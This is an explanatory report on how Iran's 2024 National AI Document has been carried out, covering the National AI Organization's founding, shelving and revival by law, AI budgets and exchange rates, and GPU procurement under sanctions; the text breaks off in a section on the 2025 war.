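# How Iran's National AI Document has been carried out since 2024

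## What did the National AI Document promise, and who was to carry it out?

Iran's National AI Document is the country's strategy for artificial intelligence. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, a state council that sets policy on culture, education and science, issued it on 20 July 2024. The Council wanted Iran to be among the world's ten leading AI countries in about a decade, and it created the National AI Organization to run the effort. Masoud Pezeshkian, who took the oath as president ten days after the document came out, inherited the strategy and the organization from the previous government.

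The top-ten ambition is older than the document. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a report by an American threat-intelligence company, traces it to November 2021, when Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged the country to become one of the top ten in AI. A rush of planning followed. Sharif University of Technology's *Iran AI Index 2024* (2024), compiled by a research centre at the Tehran university with support from the Vice Presidency for Science (the president's office for science and technology), lists five national AI documents by five different bodies. The Supreme Council wrote one. The others came from a centre in the president's office, the Ministry of Communications (still a draft), the Academy of Sciences and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which makes internet policy. On 23 June 2024, days after the Council had voted, the newspaper Iran Daily asked a member of the AI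 steering council whether Iran had an approved AI document. The member replied with a list of drafts that included the Council's.

### How the Council approved it

The Majlis, Iran's elected parliament, never voted on the National AI Document, although its research centre files the text in its database of laws as number 1811432. Resolutions of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution need no vote in parliament. The president chairs the council and the speaker of the Majlis has a seat, but Recorded Future describes it as answering only to the Supreme Leader. Ordinary laws go through the Majlis and then the Guardian Council, a panel of six clerics and six jurists that checks each bill against Islamic law and the constitution and can send it back. The president, who heads the government, then signs the laws and orders the ministries to enforce them.

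According to the header and preamble of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution's *سند ملی هوش مصنوعی جمهوری اسلامی ایران* (2024), the Council resolved on 7 November 2023 to finalise and approve a national AI document, and President Ebrahim Raisi, then its chairman, sent out the resolution on 29 December. The science and technology headquarters in the Council's secretariat drafted the document with ministries, universities and research institutes, according to Good News Agency's *Iran National AI Org. inaugurated in Tehran*, a repost of a Mehr News story.

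On 18 June 2024, at its 901st session, the Council passed a second resolution, which set up a national steering council and the National AI Organization and delegated the unfinished strategy to a smaller council that acts on the Council's behalf. The smaller council adopted the full text at its 483rd session, and the document was issued on 20 July. EghtesadOnline's *Iran approves general articles of AI Document* (2024), published the day after the June session, therefore reported only "general articles". It also describes the new organization as independent and answerable to the president. Recorded Future adds that the approval involved a review of the organization's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents to make sure the project was not "tainted by Western influence".

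Bypassing parliament weakened the document. *AI on the Legal Balance*, Farajpour and Gunkel's comparison of AI rules in five jurisdictions up to July 2026, calls it Iran's most important strategic text on AI but finds no sanctions or binding legal structure in it. The paper gives Iran 5 points out of 33 for the maturity of its AI regulation, against 30 for the European Union and 19 for China. That score is weak evidence on whether the programme worked, because it covers rules on liability, transparency and the like, which a development strategy need not supply. The missing sanctions matter more, because a ministry risked little by ignoring the document. Parliament also votes on the state budget, so the Council's strategy still depended on it for money. Parliament later wrote its own AI law, which reached the president in September 2026.

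### The vision and the seven goals

In the opening pages, the Council presents AI as a means towards a "new Islamic civilization" and sets out eleven principles. Several concern faith and the Islamic way of life. Others call for self-reliance, privacy and data security, and for dealing with the great powers in a way that breaks their monopolies. One forbids using AI to dominate people, whether the domination is by other people or by AI itself. Another warns against social isolation.

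The document's vision is for Iran to be among the ten leading AI countries by the Iranian year 1412, with an advanced ecosystem that draws on Islamic values, national capabilities and international exchange. The vision clause does not specify a ranking for judging this, and the common rankings either place Iran far from the top ten or leave it out. Recorded Future notes that Oxford Insights ranked Iran 91st of 193 countries in its 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI, and that Stanford University's comparison of 36 countries omits Iran.

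Seven goals spell out the vision. In condensed form, the Council undertook to:

1. train specialist, skilled and "committed" people, on a scale that suits a top-ten country;
2. upgrade infrastructure, meaning law and intellectual property, the National Information Network (Iran's domestic internet), big data, processing power and large domestic multimodal models;
3. raise scientific output, make Iran the AI research hub of South-West Asia and win international authority in at least one branch of the field;
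4. promote innovation for agriculture, industry and services;
5. make the economy more competitive at home and abroad, with leaps of growth in the AI economy;
6. take an active part in international cooperation, with priority for aligned countries;
7. improve governance, with stress on social justice, national security and cohesion.

Almost any outcome could count as progress on the document's goals for innovation, competitiveness or governance. An outsider can check, though, whether Iran has trained specialists, built processing infrastructure (the data centres and chips used to train and run models), developed large multimodal models (systems that handle text, images and sound together) and set up a research hub. But the document sets no size or quality for the domestic models, so a few weak ones would arguably satisfy it.

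The most useful baseline is Sharif University of Technology's index, because it came out four months after the document and compares Iran with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Israel. Research was the only area where Iran had an established position. In 2013 it led the region with 7% of the world's AI papers. Its growth then fell below the world average, Saudi Arabia overtook it in 2022, and in 2023 Iran had 3.2% of high-impact papers. The index forecast that Turkey would also overtake Iran within three years. To become the region's hub, Iran had to reverse a decade of relative decline.

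About 3,500 people a year finished a master's degree or doctorate in AI-related computer engineering, a number that had hardly changed in recent years despite the boom in the field. Iran ranked last of the five countries compared in the region for processing power, and the researchers could not establish exactly how much computing capacity it had. They estimated that 17% of Iranian businesses used AI, which put the country at least seven years behind the world average. They blamed this on a shortage of skilled people and suitable infrastructure. So the first two goals address real obstacles.

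The goal on international cooperation fits the baseline less well. Iranian AI researchers' main foreign partners were in the United States, Canada and Australia, with China fourth. Giving priority to aligned countries would mean building up ties that were mostly weaker than these.

### Why the target year is often given as 2032

The year 1412 runs from March 2033 to March 2034, which agrees with the document's ten-year horizon and with the "within 10 years" that EghtesadOnline reported in June 2024. Yet English-language accounts usually give 2032, including bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*. *Control Over Innovation* (2025), an investigation by Filterwatch, which monitors internet controls in Iran, also gives 2032, even though it links to the Persian text.

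The 2032 date most likely comes from an earlier plan. In January 2022, well before the Council began its document, Iranian officials were presenting a roadmap for reaching the top ten by 2032. According to Recorded Future, the roadmap's targets were $8 billion of investment, AI in 45% of industries, a 12% share of GDP, and 600,000 trained experts by the Iranian year 1410. That year ends in March 2032, which may explain the date.

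The roadmap's numbers are far more concrete than anything in the document's vision and goals, but the Council did not repeat them there, so they are a poor yardstick for the document. They also seem to have been unrealistic from the start. At 3,500 graduates a year, training 600,000 experts would take about 170 years, though the planners presumably had much shorter courses in mind as well.

### The missing targets

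The Council meant to set numerical targets for five years because, according to the last lines of Article 3, AI changes too fast for ten-year indicators. Those lines introduce the targets with "as follows", but the nine-page print from the Majlis Research Center's database, dated 6 January 2026, ends there without the table, and no fuller copy has been found. The available text therefore lacks the five-year targets, which would fall due around 2029, as well as the duties of each body and any funding clause.

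Article 1 and Filterwatch's account both give signs of what the rest contains. Article 1 defines "the Organization" as the National AI Organization, but the surviving articles never use the term again, so the clauses on its work must come later. Filterwatch says the document sets a target of 50,000 "person-courses" of employee training and supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under lighter rules. Neither is in the nine pages. A person-course is one person taking one course, so 50,000 could mean 10,000 employees taking five courses each. If the figure is right, it is modest for a country that aims to rank in the top ten.

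Sources conflict on whether the document came with funding. Sharif University of Technology lists financial support among the document's fields, and Recorded Future reports that the Council approved a budget of 3.5 trillion tomans. But Filterwatch cites critics, including the head of an Iranian technology company, who consider the document "more aspirational than realistic" because it specifies no resources. Both could be true if the Council endorsed financial support in principle and left others to set the amounts. A University of Tehran study based on nine expert interviews, *الگوی حکمرانی ارزش‌مبنای هوش مصنوعی در ایران* (roughly, "A value-based model for governing AI in Iran"), also starts from a gap between the document's principles and its means of execution.

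The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution sent the document to seventeen bodies, and the list gives some idea of who was to carry it out. It includes the cabinet, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, eight ministries, the management of the religious seminaries and the National AI Organization. The Vice Presidency for Science is also on the list, but the surviving text gives no indication of how work was to be divided between it and the National AI Organization. The list also includes the Ministry of Communications and the National Center for Cyberspace, which had prepared an AI document of their own. The Plan and Budget Organization, which drafts the state budget, is not on the list, although its head attends the cabinet.

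### From Raisi to Pezeshkian

The presidency changed hands twice between May and July 2024. Raisi died in a helicopter crash on 19 May 2024. First Vice President Mohammad Mokhber became interim president and, as Good News Agency reports, chaired the meeting that agreed to set up the organization. Pezeshkian won the run-off election on 5 July. By 10 July the organization had opened in Tehran, and the outgoing vice president for science attended the ceremony, according to TV BRICS's *Iran opens national artificial intelligence organisation* (2024). The strategy it was to carry out appeared ten days later, and Pezeshkian took the oath on 30 July.

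In less than five weeks, an interim government founded the organization, opened it and issued its strategy. The opening and the strategy both came after voters had elected Pezeshkian, whose government inherited an institution it had not designed. It is unclear whether Mokhber's team hurried in order to limit his choices.

In August 2024, Recorded Future reports, Khamenei told the new administration that Raisi's initiative "unfortunately remains unfinished" and that the organization should continue it under the president's direct supervision. Pezeshkian appointed his first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, an electrical engineer with two degrees from Stanford, to chair the organization and its strategic council. Hossein Afshin, a professor of mechanical engineering at Sharif whom Pezeshkian had also made head of the Vice Presidency for Science, became secretary. Afshin now ran both the president's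 science office and the day-to-day business of an organization that the Council had set up to be independent. In May 2025 the government shelved the organization in favour of an office under Afshin's vice presidency.

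## What happened to the National AI Organization?

Iran has founded the National AI Organization twice, first through a resolution of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution in June 2024 and then through a law passed by parliament that reached President Pezeshkian in September 2026. In between, his government set the organization aside in favour of an office under the Vice Presidency for Science. The available accounts do not mention the organization having its own staff at any stage, and no appointment of a head under the new law had been reported by early December 2026.

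### The organization that Mokhber opened

Mohammad Mokhber, then interim president, inaugurated the organization on a Tuesday, according to Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*. The date was almost certainly 9 July 2024, since the organization had opened by the 10th. It was to carry out the national AI strategy under the presidency, working closely with private companies. Mokhber promised money for infrastructure, with support from the National Development Fund (Iran's sovereign wealth fund), and help for companies developing advanced models. The organization was also to work with the Ministry of Communications to get data ready for use.

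Iran Daily reports that the organization was expected to have a budget of around $5 billion. That looks unrealistic, because nine months later, according to Filterwatch, the communications minister put Iran's AI investment at less than $50 million. Iran Daily doesn't name a head or any staff. It lists the organization's tasks but not its powers, so it is unclear whether the organization could instruct ministries or only ask for their help.

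Pezeshkian later appointed Aref as the organization's chairman and Afshin as its secretary. Both were prominent officials who already had major government jobs, so the organization had no full-time leader.

Before the National AI Organization, Iran already had a Headquarters for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics under President Raisi, Recorded Future reports. Its secretary, Reshad Hosseini, was to draw up a technology roadmap and make use of the country's own innovators. A strategic council of ministers and heads of institutions was to "implement, coordinate, and monitor" a national AI document, which was much the same assignment as the organization's.

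### Why the cabinet preferred a headquarters

On 13 May 2025, ten months after the inauguration, the government approved a Headquarters for the Development of AI Technology under the Vice Presidency for Science. Filterwatch writes that this "effectively shelved" the National AI Organization. The Supreme Council's resolution founding the organization was apparently not repealed, but the government had stopped implementing it.

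The change may have made little difference to the staff, since Afshin was in charge before and after, but the new body has a lower rank. The Council had designed the organization to be independent and report to the president, whereas the AI Headquarters is an office inside one vice presidency. This makes it harder for its staff to overrule the Ministry of Communications or the Ministry of Defence when either wants to act on its own.

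Filterwatch does not report the government's reasons or any statement by Afshin on the choice, but some practical motives seem plausible. The Vice Presidency for Science already ran most of the AI projects, and an independent organization would have needed its own management and administration, or taken people from the vice presidency. A headquarters was also a familiar arrangement from Raisi's time. Pezeshkian's ministers had little reason to be attached to an institution that an interim government had opened days after he won the election.

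Filterwatch attributes the reversals to "deep internal power struggles". That is plausible, but the only evidence is the reversals themselves, and a cabinet that simply wanted to avoid a duplicate agency could have made the same decision. Moving the work to a vice presidency does count against a purely administrative explanation, because it appears to conflict with Khamenei's August 2024 instruction to keep the organization under the president's direct supervision. However, the cabinet could have argued that the Vice Presidency for Science is part of the president's office.

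### The National AI Development Program

The Headquarters has its own plan, the National AI Development Program. Filterwatch describes it as a 23-page executive roadmap with 15 axes, or lines of work, meant to apply until the final governance structure is settled. Filterwatch does not list the axes, so it is unclear whether they have budgets, deadlines or responsible ministries. This matters because critics already fault the National AI Document for specifying no resources. If the program does specify them, it is the closest thing Iran has to a working plan for AI.

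Filterwatch dates the program to August 2024, nine months before the government approved the Headquarters that supposedly released it, so the date is doubtful. The older AI and robotics headquarters could have written it. But the program applies "until the final governance structure is determined", which fits the summer of 2025 much better, when the cabinet had chosen one structure and parliament was working on another. Filterwatch also called the roadmap current when it published its investigation at the end of September 2025. August 2025 is more likely, and 2024 may be an error, but no second source confirms either date.

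The plan that ministries and companies had came from a temporary office. The office's future depended on a bill in parliament, and a new organization could replace both the office and its plan.

### Parliament revives the organization

Four days after the cabinet's decision, parliament approved the outline of the National AI Bill, which would bring the organization back. Farajpour and Gunkel date this vote to 16 May 2025, but that was a Friday, Iran's day of rest, so 17 May, the date Filterwatch implies, is more probable. The vote accepted the bill in principle, and the bill then went to parliament's Industries and Mines Commission, which worked on the details.

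Filterwatch describes the vote as effectively overruling the government. It was a political rebuff, but it had no legal force, and the cabinet's decision stood. The vote was not necessarily a response to that decision. Lawmakers are unlikely to have written a national AI bill in four days, so the two plans were probably developed at the same time, and ministers may well have known the vote was coming.

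Lawmakers argued that AI was transforming the world and that Iran needed to secure a strong position in it, according to TV BRICS's *Iran’s parliament drafts national AI bill to regulate and accelerate development* (2025), which draws on the Iranian news agency Mehr. They proposed an organization directly under the president's office, with clear authority and independent funding, to be responsible for infrastructure, research, regulation and dealings with the private sector. They also planned separate support for AI start-ups and for "knowledge-based" companies, the official category for technology firms, so that the two schemes would not overlap. Parliament hoped to debate the whole bill before the 2026 budget.

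There is a good argument for putting one body in charge of AI policy. The Supreme Council, the vice presidency and parliament all make policy, and Filterwatch warns of duplicated work and wasted resources, and of long-term planning that suffers because nobody is in overall command. But a headquarters with the president's firm backing might do the job as well as an independent organization, which would be just one more body competing over AI policy if ministries ignored it. The lawmakers' plan depended on the organization actually getting the authority and money.

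Parliament then took up the bill article by article. On 15 October 2025, according to Farajpour and Gunkel, it passed Article 2, which sets up a National AI Steering Council chaired by the president. Raisi had already tried to establish such a council. On 26 October, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025), lawmakers approved an amended Article 3, which founds the National AI Organization as an independent body under the president's supervision, using existing national resources.

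According to *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*, a report by the Iranian news agency IMNA, the president appoints the organization's head, and the organization must prepare a statute and submit it to the cabinet for approval within three months of the law's enactment. A statute would normally set out the organization's structure and duties. The organization must prepare and submit it jointly with the Vice Presidency for Science, the state's personnel office, the Plan and Budget Organization and five ministries (science, health, communications, labour and education).

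This procedure returns much of the decision to the government. The cabinet that had shelved the organization in May would approve its statute, and the Vice Presidency for Science, which stood to lose its leading role, would help write it. The organization is supposed to draft its own statute, so it needs a head first, but IMNA mentions no deadline for the president to name one.

### An organization made from existing staff and money

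In September 2025 the lawmakers wanted independent funding, but five weeks later they voted for an organization built from existing state resources. A likely reason is Article 75 of Iran's constitution, which lets members of parliament propose a bill that raises public spending only if they also specify where the money will come from. Farajpour and Gunkel call the AI bill a *tarh*, the Persian term for a bill from members rather than the government, so the rule would have applied. Relying on existing resources avoids the need to specify a new source of money.

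It also means that the organization must get all its staff and money from other offices, at least until a later budget gives it its own line. The obvious source is the Vice Presidency for Science, with its AI Headquarters. If the whole Headquarters moved over, much the same people would run much the same projects under a different head, with more direct access to the president. That would be quick and cheap, and it would avoid creating a second set of AI officials. But the main gain would be authority, since a transfer adds no engineers or computing power.

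The other possibility is that several ministries each give up a few posts. Ministries seldom volunteer their best people or their budgets, and a new organization without a statute would have little power to make them. The Plan and Budget Organization and the personnel office could settle such disputes, which is presumably why parliament gave them a part in drafting the statute. The new organization's independence would then be partly nominal, because its head would answer to the president but other departments would decide its staff and budget.

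### From a pending bill to a law

In July 2026, nine months after the October votes, the bill was still pending. Farajpour and Gunkel found that it was not in force, that some articles were awaiting a second reading and that nobody had formed the organization. They give a country the top mark for an independent supervisory body if it has an explicit legal basis, the basis is in force, and there are sanctions and an institution to apply them. Iran met only the first condition, through the vote on the founding article, and received a "weak". They write that a higher mark would confuse what lawmakers intend with what exists.

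Farajpour and Gunkel also argue that the organization should license high-risk AI systems, keep assessing their risks, penalise violations and handle users' complaints, with enough financial and organisational independence to do so. These are a regulator's tasks, but the lawmakers mostly described a development agency that would also regulate. An agency judged on how fast the industry grows has a reason to regulate it leniently. Funding from existing appropriations makes the financial independence that Farajpour and Gunkel call for even harder to achieve.

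Either the remaining steps then went quickly or the paper's information on parliament was somewhat out of date. On 13 September 2026, Iran's Arabic-language state broadcaster, Al-Alam, reported in *إيران تقر قانونا وطنيا لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had sent the law to Pezeshkian for enforcement. The law has 12 articles and eight clauses. The Guardian Council had approved it, but Al-Alam does not mention whether the Council first asked for changes.

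After October 2025, the provision founding the organization moved from Article 3 to Article 2, which also covers the steering council's secretariat. Parliament may have merged the two articles, perhaps so that the organization can serve as the secretariat. The main design remains an independent organization under the president's supervision, formed from existing facilities, appropriations and staff and bound by the laws and regulations already in force.

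The new legal basis is a gain for the organization's supporters. The cabinet could sideline the organization in 2025, when it was based on a resolution of the Supreme Council, but it cannot lawfully replace a body established by an act of parliament unless parliament amends the act. The cabinet can still be slow to carry out the act. Al-Alam's summary covers little beyond the founding article and does not explain what happens to the AI Headquarters. If the law leaves the Headquarters in place, Iran will have two central AI offices, and the law will have to divide the work between them.

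By early December 2026, no reports had appeared that a head had been appointed or a statute approved. The statute was not yet overdue, because the three-month limit, if it survived into the final law, would end on 13 December at the earliest, counting from the day Ghalibaf sent the law to the president. The lack of a reported head is more worrying, because a new appointee would have little time left to agree a text with eight other bodies.

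The Vice Presidency for Science still seems to represent the government publicly on AI. Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026), published on 2 December, lists the vice president for science and a national exhibition of AI achievements among its keywords, but not the National AI Organization. Keywords are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the government not yet having moved the work to the new organization.

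## How much money and computing power has the programme had?

In the Iranian year 1404 (March 2025 to March 2026), the programme had at most around $50 million from the budget, and the National Development Fund had promised roughly $100 million more in loans. The Vice Presidency for Science had spent much of its previous year's money on GPUs, the graphics processors that train and run AI models, but the government has apparently never published how many it owns or which type. In April 2026 an airstrike destroyed servers at Sharif University of Technology, which helped build the National AI Platform.

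### Budget money, grants and loans

The clearest budget figure is the 4 trillion tomans that Filterwatch reports the Vice Presidency for Science secured in the 2025 budget bill. Filterwatch lists this as AI funding, but the vice presidency also pays for quantum technology, photonics and other fields, so AI's share may be smaller. Individual ministries each had an estimated 13 to 15 billion tomans (less than $200,000) for the "Government AI Assistant", a tool for officials.

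Other sums are only announcements, including the Supreme Council's 3.5 trillion tomans, since the Council does not vote on the state budget. Recorded Future also cites a Tehran Times report of 50 trillion rials (5 trillion tomans) for developing "AI operators" in 1403, the year before. Neither figure comes with evidence that the treasury released the money.

The National Development Fund mostly makes loans. According to Filterwatch, it has allocated 5.6 trillion tomans in loans to knowledge-based companies and planned another 1.5 trillion for 2025. Firms have to repay this money, and the loans are not limited to AI, so the 7.1 trillion cannot all be counted as AI spending.

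The Fund made a more specific commitment to fund AI in January 2025, in an agreement with the Ministry of Science, which oversees the universities. Tabnak's *Iran grants over $115 mln to local AI research* (2025) lists 12.5 trillion rials ($15.6 million) in grants to help universities and private research centres commercialise their projects, and $100 million in loans. These add up to the $115.6 million that Press TV reported. In return, the Fund no longer had to pay tax bills from the previous couple of years. The treasury therefore bore part of the cost, and the state as a whole put in less new money than the headline figure.

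The Iranian news agency ANA, in *Iran Allocates 2 Credit Lines to Develop AI* (2025), gives the smaller sum as 1.2 billion tomans, or about $15,000. This is almost certainly a mistake for 1.2 trillion, which nearly matches Tabnak's figure. ANA also calls the sum a credit line rather than a grant, a difference that is harder to explain as a mistake.

The other report is CISTC's *Iran invests $100mn to advance AI applications*, an undated item from the vice presidency's centre for international cooperation. It describes a $100 million agreement between the Fund and the Vice Presidency for Science, reached after six months of negotiations, with a joint fund that would finance companies repeatedly. This is probably the same money as the $100 million credit line reported by ANA, since ANA mentions the vice presidency and the Fund as partners in the same announcement, and nobody seems to have reported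 a total of $200 million.

### What the sums are worth in dollars

Iran has several exchange rates, and the dollar value of a budget line can triple depending on which one is used. The vice presidency's budget was 4 trillion tomans, or 40 trillion rials. In May 2025 bne IntelliNews converted 6 trillion rials into $7.2 million, which implies about 833,000 rials to the dollar. At that rate the budget was worth $48 million. Tabnak's figures imply a rate of about 800,000, which makes it $50 million. That rate was close to the open-market rate in January 2025, when parliament was still working on the budget.

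The rial then fell further. In December 2025 the government presented its budget for 1405 (March 2026 to March 2027), and commentators converted it at different rates. *Tax Increase in Iran to Finance the IRGC and Religious Institutions*, from the American think tank Middle East Forum, uses an official rate of about 852,500 rials to the dollar. *145% Increase in Iran's Defense and Security Budget for 1405*, from the Iranian news agency WANA, estimates 1.3 million.

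| Rials per dollar | Where the rate comes from | Value of 4 trillion tomans |
|---|---|---|
| about 420,000 | The Supreme Council's 3.5 trillion tomans, given as $83 million (Recorded Future) | $95 million |
| 500,000 | The 50 trillion rials for 1403, given as $100 million (Recorded Future) | $80 million |
| about 800,000 | The Fund's grants, January 2025 (Tabnak) | $50 million |
| about 833,000 | Support for technology projects, May 2025 (bne IntelliNews) | $48 million |
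| about 852,500 | Official rate in the 1405 budget (Middle East Forum) | $47 million |
| 1,300,000 | Estimated rate for the 1405 budget (WANA) | $31 million |

The two lowest exchange rates make the programme look much better funded than it was. Recorded Future warns that Iranian dollar conversions do not always reflect established rates or real purchasing power. The market rate matters most for this programme because it has to buy its GPUs abroad. At that rate, a budget of 4 trillion tomans could buy $50 million of equipment in January 2025 but only $31 million by the end of the year.

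### The gap with Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Filterwatch reports that in April 2025 Communications Minister Sattar Hashemi compared Iran's investment of less than $50 million with about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia and $1.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates. His figure for Iran is close to the dollar value of the vice presidency's budget of 4 trillion tomans, so he may have been quoting that. He can't have been counting the Fund's $100 million in loans, either because he left loans out or because companies had not yet received much of the money.

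The Saudi figure is doubtful. Recorded Future puts Saudi Arabia's AI budget at about $2 billion, a tenth of Hashemi's number, and the UAE's at $1.2 billion. Hashemi's total also covers "smartening", which could include a lot of ordinary digitisation, and a minister who wants more money has a reason to pick the largest comparison available. Even so, the vice presidency's whole budget and the Fund's promised grants and loans together come to only about $164 million, roughly a seventh of the UAE's budget and a twelfth of Saudi Arabia's by the lower estimates.

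### The 1405 budget and the money actually paid out

No figure for AI in the 1405 budget has been found. The general budget outlook was already poor before the war began in February 2026. Sinaiee (2025) reports in *Iranian workers and consumers to bear cost of budget deficit, experts warn* that economists widely called the draft budget the most contractionary in decades. According to the Middle East Forum, the government cut its projected oil export revenue by 63%. The National Development Fund also depends on oil revenue, so falling exports would leave it with less to lend.

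Defence was an exception, with WANA reporting a nominal increase of about 145% in defence and security funding, to $9.23 billion. Another 4 trillion tomans for the vice presidency would be about one three-hundredth of that total at the same exchange rate. The 2026 AI law adds little money because it relies on existing resources.

No published accounts show how much the Fund has paid out for AI, or how much of its budget the vice presidency received. The best evidence of real spending is Afshin's remark to members of parliament in spring 2025, quoted in CISTC's *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*, that his office had put a significant portion of its resources for 1403 into GPUs. The 6 trillion rials that bne IntelliNews mentions also went to 190 actual projects, but most of them aimed to raise domestic production and reduce raw-material exports.

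### Why Iran cannot buy advanced chips openly

Most AI developers use GPUs from Nvidia, an American company. US sanctions ban the export of almost any American technology to Iran, including resale through other countries, so a foreign dealer who resells Nvidia chips to Iran breaks US law and risks losing access to American suppliers and banks. Separate US controls on the most powerful chips make them harder to buy in countries from which they might reach Iran. The US had tightened controls on exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to some Middle Eastern countries before Iran announced its first GPU data centre, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system*. The Biden administration announced further restrictions in January 2025, according to Recorded Future. The Trump administration dropped them in May but kept the embargo on Iran.

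Iran International (2025) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have sanctioned Sharif University, the programme's main academic partner, over its part in military and ballistic missile projects. A European firm would therefore have trouble selling the university a server even if the chips inside had no connection to the United States.

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the older United Nations sanctions through "snapback", a procedure attached to the 2015 nuclear deal. The sanctions target weapons and Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and do not single out AI chips. But they restrict some goods with both civilian and military uses, and call on all UN members to inspect suspicious cargo. China and Russia reject the snapback as invalid. Iran already had to buy GPUs through middlemen, and the snapback probably affected those purchases mainly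 by making shipping, insurance and payments more expensive.

Sanctions have never completely stopped computing hardware from reaching Iran. In 2021 Iran launched Simorgh, a supercomputer at Amirkabir University of Technology with a reported speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations a second. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer* describes it as a black-market machine. Iranian researchers badly needed it. HPCwire's *Iran Launches Simorgh Supercomputer* (2021) quotes the head of a state research institute as saying that they had to send data abroad for processing and sometimes waited months for results. Smuggling can supply a machine of that size, but it is much harder to smuggle thousands of matching GPUs, the networking equipment that connects them and the spare parts to keep them running.

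### The GPU farm

The GPU farm was supposed to give universities and companies shared access to such chips. Officials have announced its opening several times:

- **February 2025:** Mojtaba Alizadeh, an assistant to Afshin, promised a first farm at a university in May and three farms by June, in Tehran, on Kish Island and in other provinces. The Kish farm, one of the best equipped, was for the oil industry, according to ANA's *VP: AI Enters Operational Phase in Iran* (2025).
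- **March 2025:** At the launch of the National AI Platform, Afshin said that the farm was ready and would start work within days. "The latest global equipment has been procured and installed," he said, according to CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*.
- **May 2025:** The GPU data centres reached an operational pilot phase at Pardis Technology Park, near Tehran, according to Filterwatch.
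- **August 2025:** Afshin said that his office had the equipment and was trying to bring all the GPUs online by late September, as Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reports. ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025) gives early October. The two dates may be translations of the same Persian month, Mehr, which begins around 23 September.

Afshin's statements in March and August are hard to reconcile, because if everything had been installed in March, switching it on should not have taken another six months. The most charitable reading is that a first batch was running in spring and the rest came later. This would also fit his remark to parliament that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had already connected to the AI platform.

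No announcement has been found that the whole farm is running, nor any news of the farms on Kish or in the provinces. The latest official claim is from June 2026, when Afshin told a press conference that "a major investment was made to expand the country's processing capacity", according to the Press TV story *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 countries in AI knowledge creation* (2026). He apparently gave no chip count, model or opening date.

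If the vice presidency had spent the equivalent of its entire 2025 budget, $48 million, on H100-class GPUs at a guessed price of $40,000 each, including servers and the middlemen's margin, it would have bought 1,200 of them. The real GPU farm is probably smaller, because the office had other things to pay for. Armenia, a neighbour with about three million people, is finishing a centre with more than 6,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, according to *Armenia as a Global AI Hub*, by the country's Ministry of High-Tech Industry. With 1,200 older chips, Iranian researchers could adapt existing models and train modest ones of their own, but they could not compete with the leading AI companies.

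### Domestic chips and electricity

Iran's long-term response to the embargo is the Sahand project, which Afshin announced in December 2024. Filterwatch describes it as an effort to make AI chips domestically. Recorded Future, citing Iranian media, reports the more modest aim of producing silicon wafers that are 99.9999999% pure, as the first step in a domestic supply chain. Wafers are the blank discs on which chips are built. The hardest part comes afterwards, when machines print billions of transistors on each wafer. Very few companies can do this well enough for modern GPUs, and they depend on Western equipment that Iran cannot legally buy. So even if Sahand succeeds, it will not supply the GPU farm for many years.

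Recorded Future found a two-million-square-foot facility under construction near a silica plant in Sahand, in north-western Iran. The facility could be part of the project, but Recorded Future's latest satellite images are from May 2024, seven months before Afshin's announcement, so it may have been meant for something else. In June 2026 Afshin still called microelectronics a strategic priority but reported no chips from the project.

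Electricity is a less immediate limit than chips. Filterwatch cites a 2025 report by IDCA, a data-centre industry body, that identifies power supply as the main risk to Iran's position in the regional AI race. Iran's grid is ageing and shortages are regular. The Armenian centre's 18 megawatts work out at about 3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a farm of 1,200 GPUs would need less than 4 megawatts, which Iran can supply if the government gives the site priority. Blackouts could still interrupt training runs, and the grid would become a serious obstacle if Iran ever obtained tens of thousands of chips.

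### China, Russia and the Shanghai organization

Cooperation with China and Russia has produced agreements but no known supply of GPUs. Filterwatch notes that Iran's 25-year cooperation programme with China mentions AI, and that Iran has signed similar agreements with Russia. China is the more useful partner for computing because it makes its own AI chips, though Chinese companies want most of them. Russia is under heavy sanctions and has its own chip shortage. Russian help is easier to see in weapons, where Recorded Future (2026) expects Iran to benefit from Russian advances in AI-enabled drones.

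Tabnak reports that in January 2025 Hashemi also wanted a partnership with AI powers such as South Korea to obtain technology and equipment. South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI chips, but it is a US ally, and its companies have too much business in America to risk it for Iran.

In July 2026 Iran joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls Iran a founding member. This is debatable, because Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) uses that term for the countries that signed on 16 July, and Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Membership lets Iran take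 part in discussions of AI rules and fits the National AI Document's goal of working with aligned countries. But *Iran Joins the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions research, applications and governance, not hardware or money.

### What the wars did to the infrastructure

The twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025 came after the pilot at Pardis and before early autumn, when Afshin hoped to have all the GPUs online. In August he warned of a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances", but in Iran Daily's account he did not directly blame the war. The authorities cut most Iranians off from the global internet for several days during the war.

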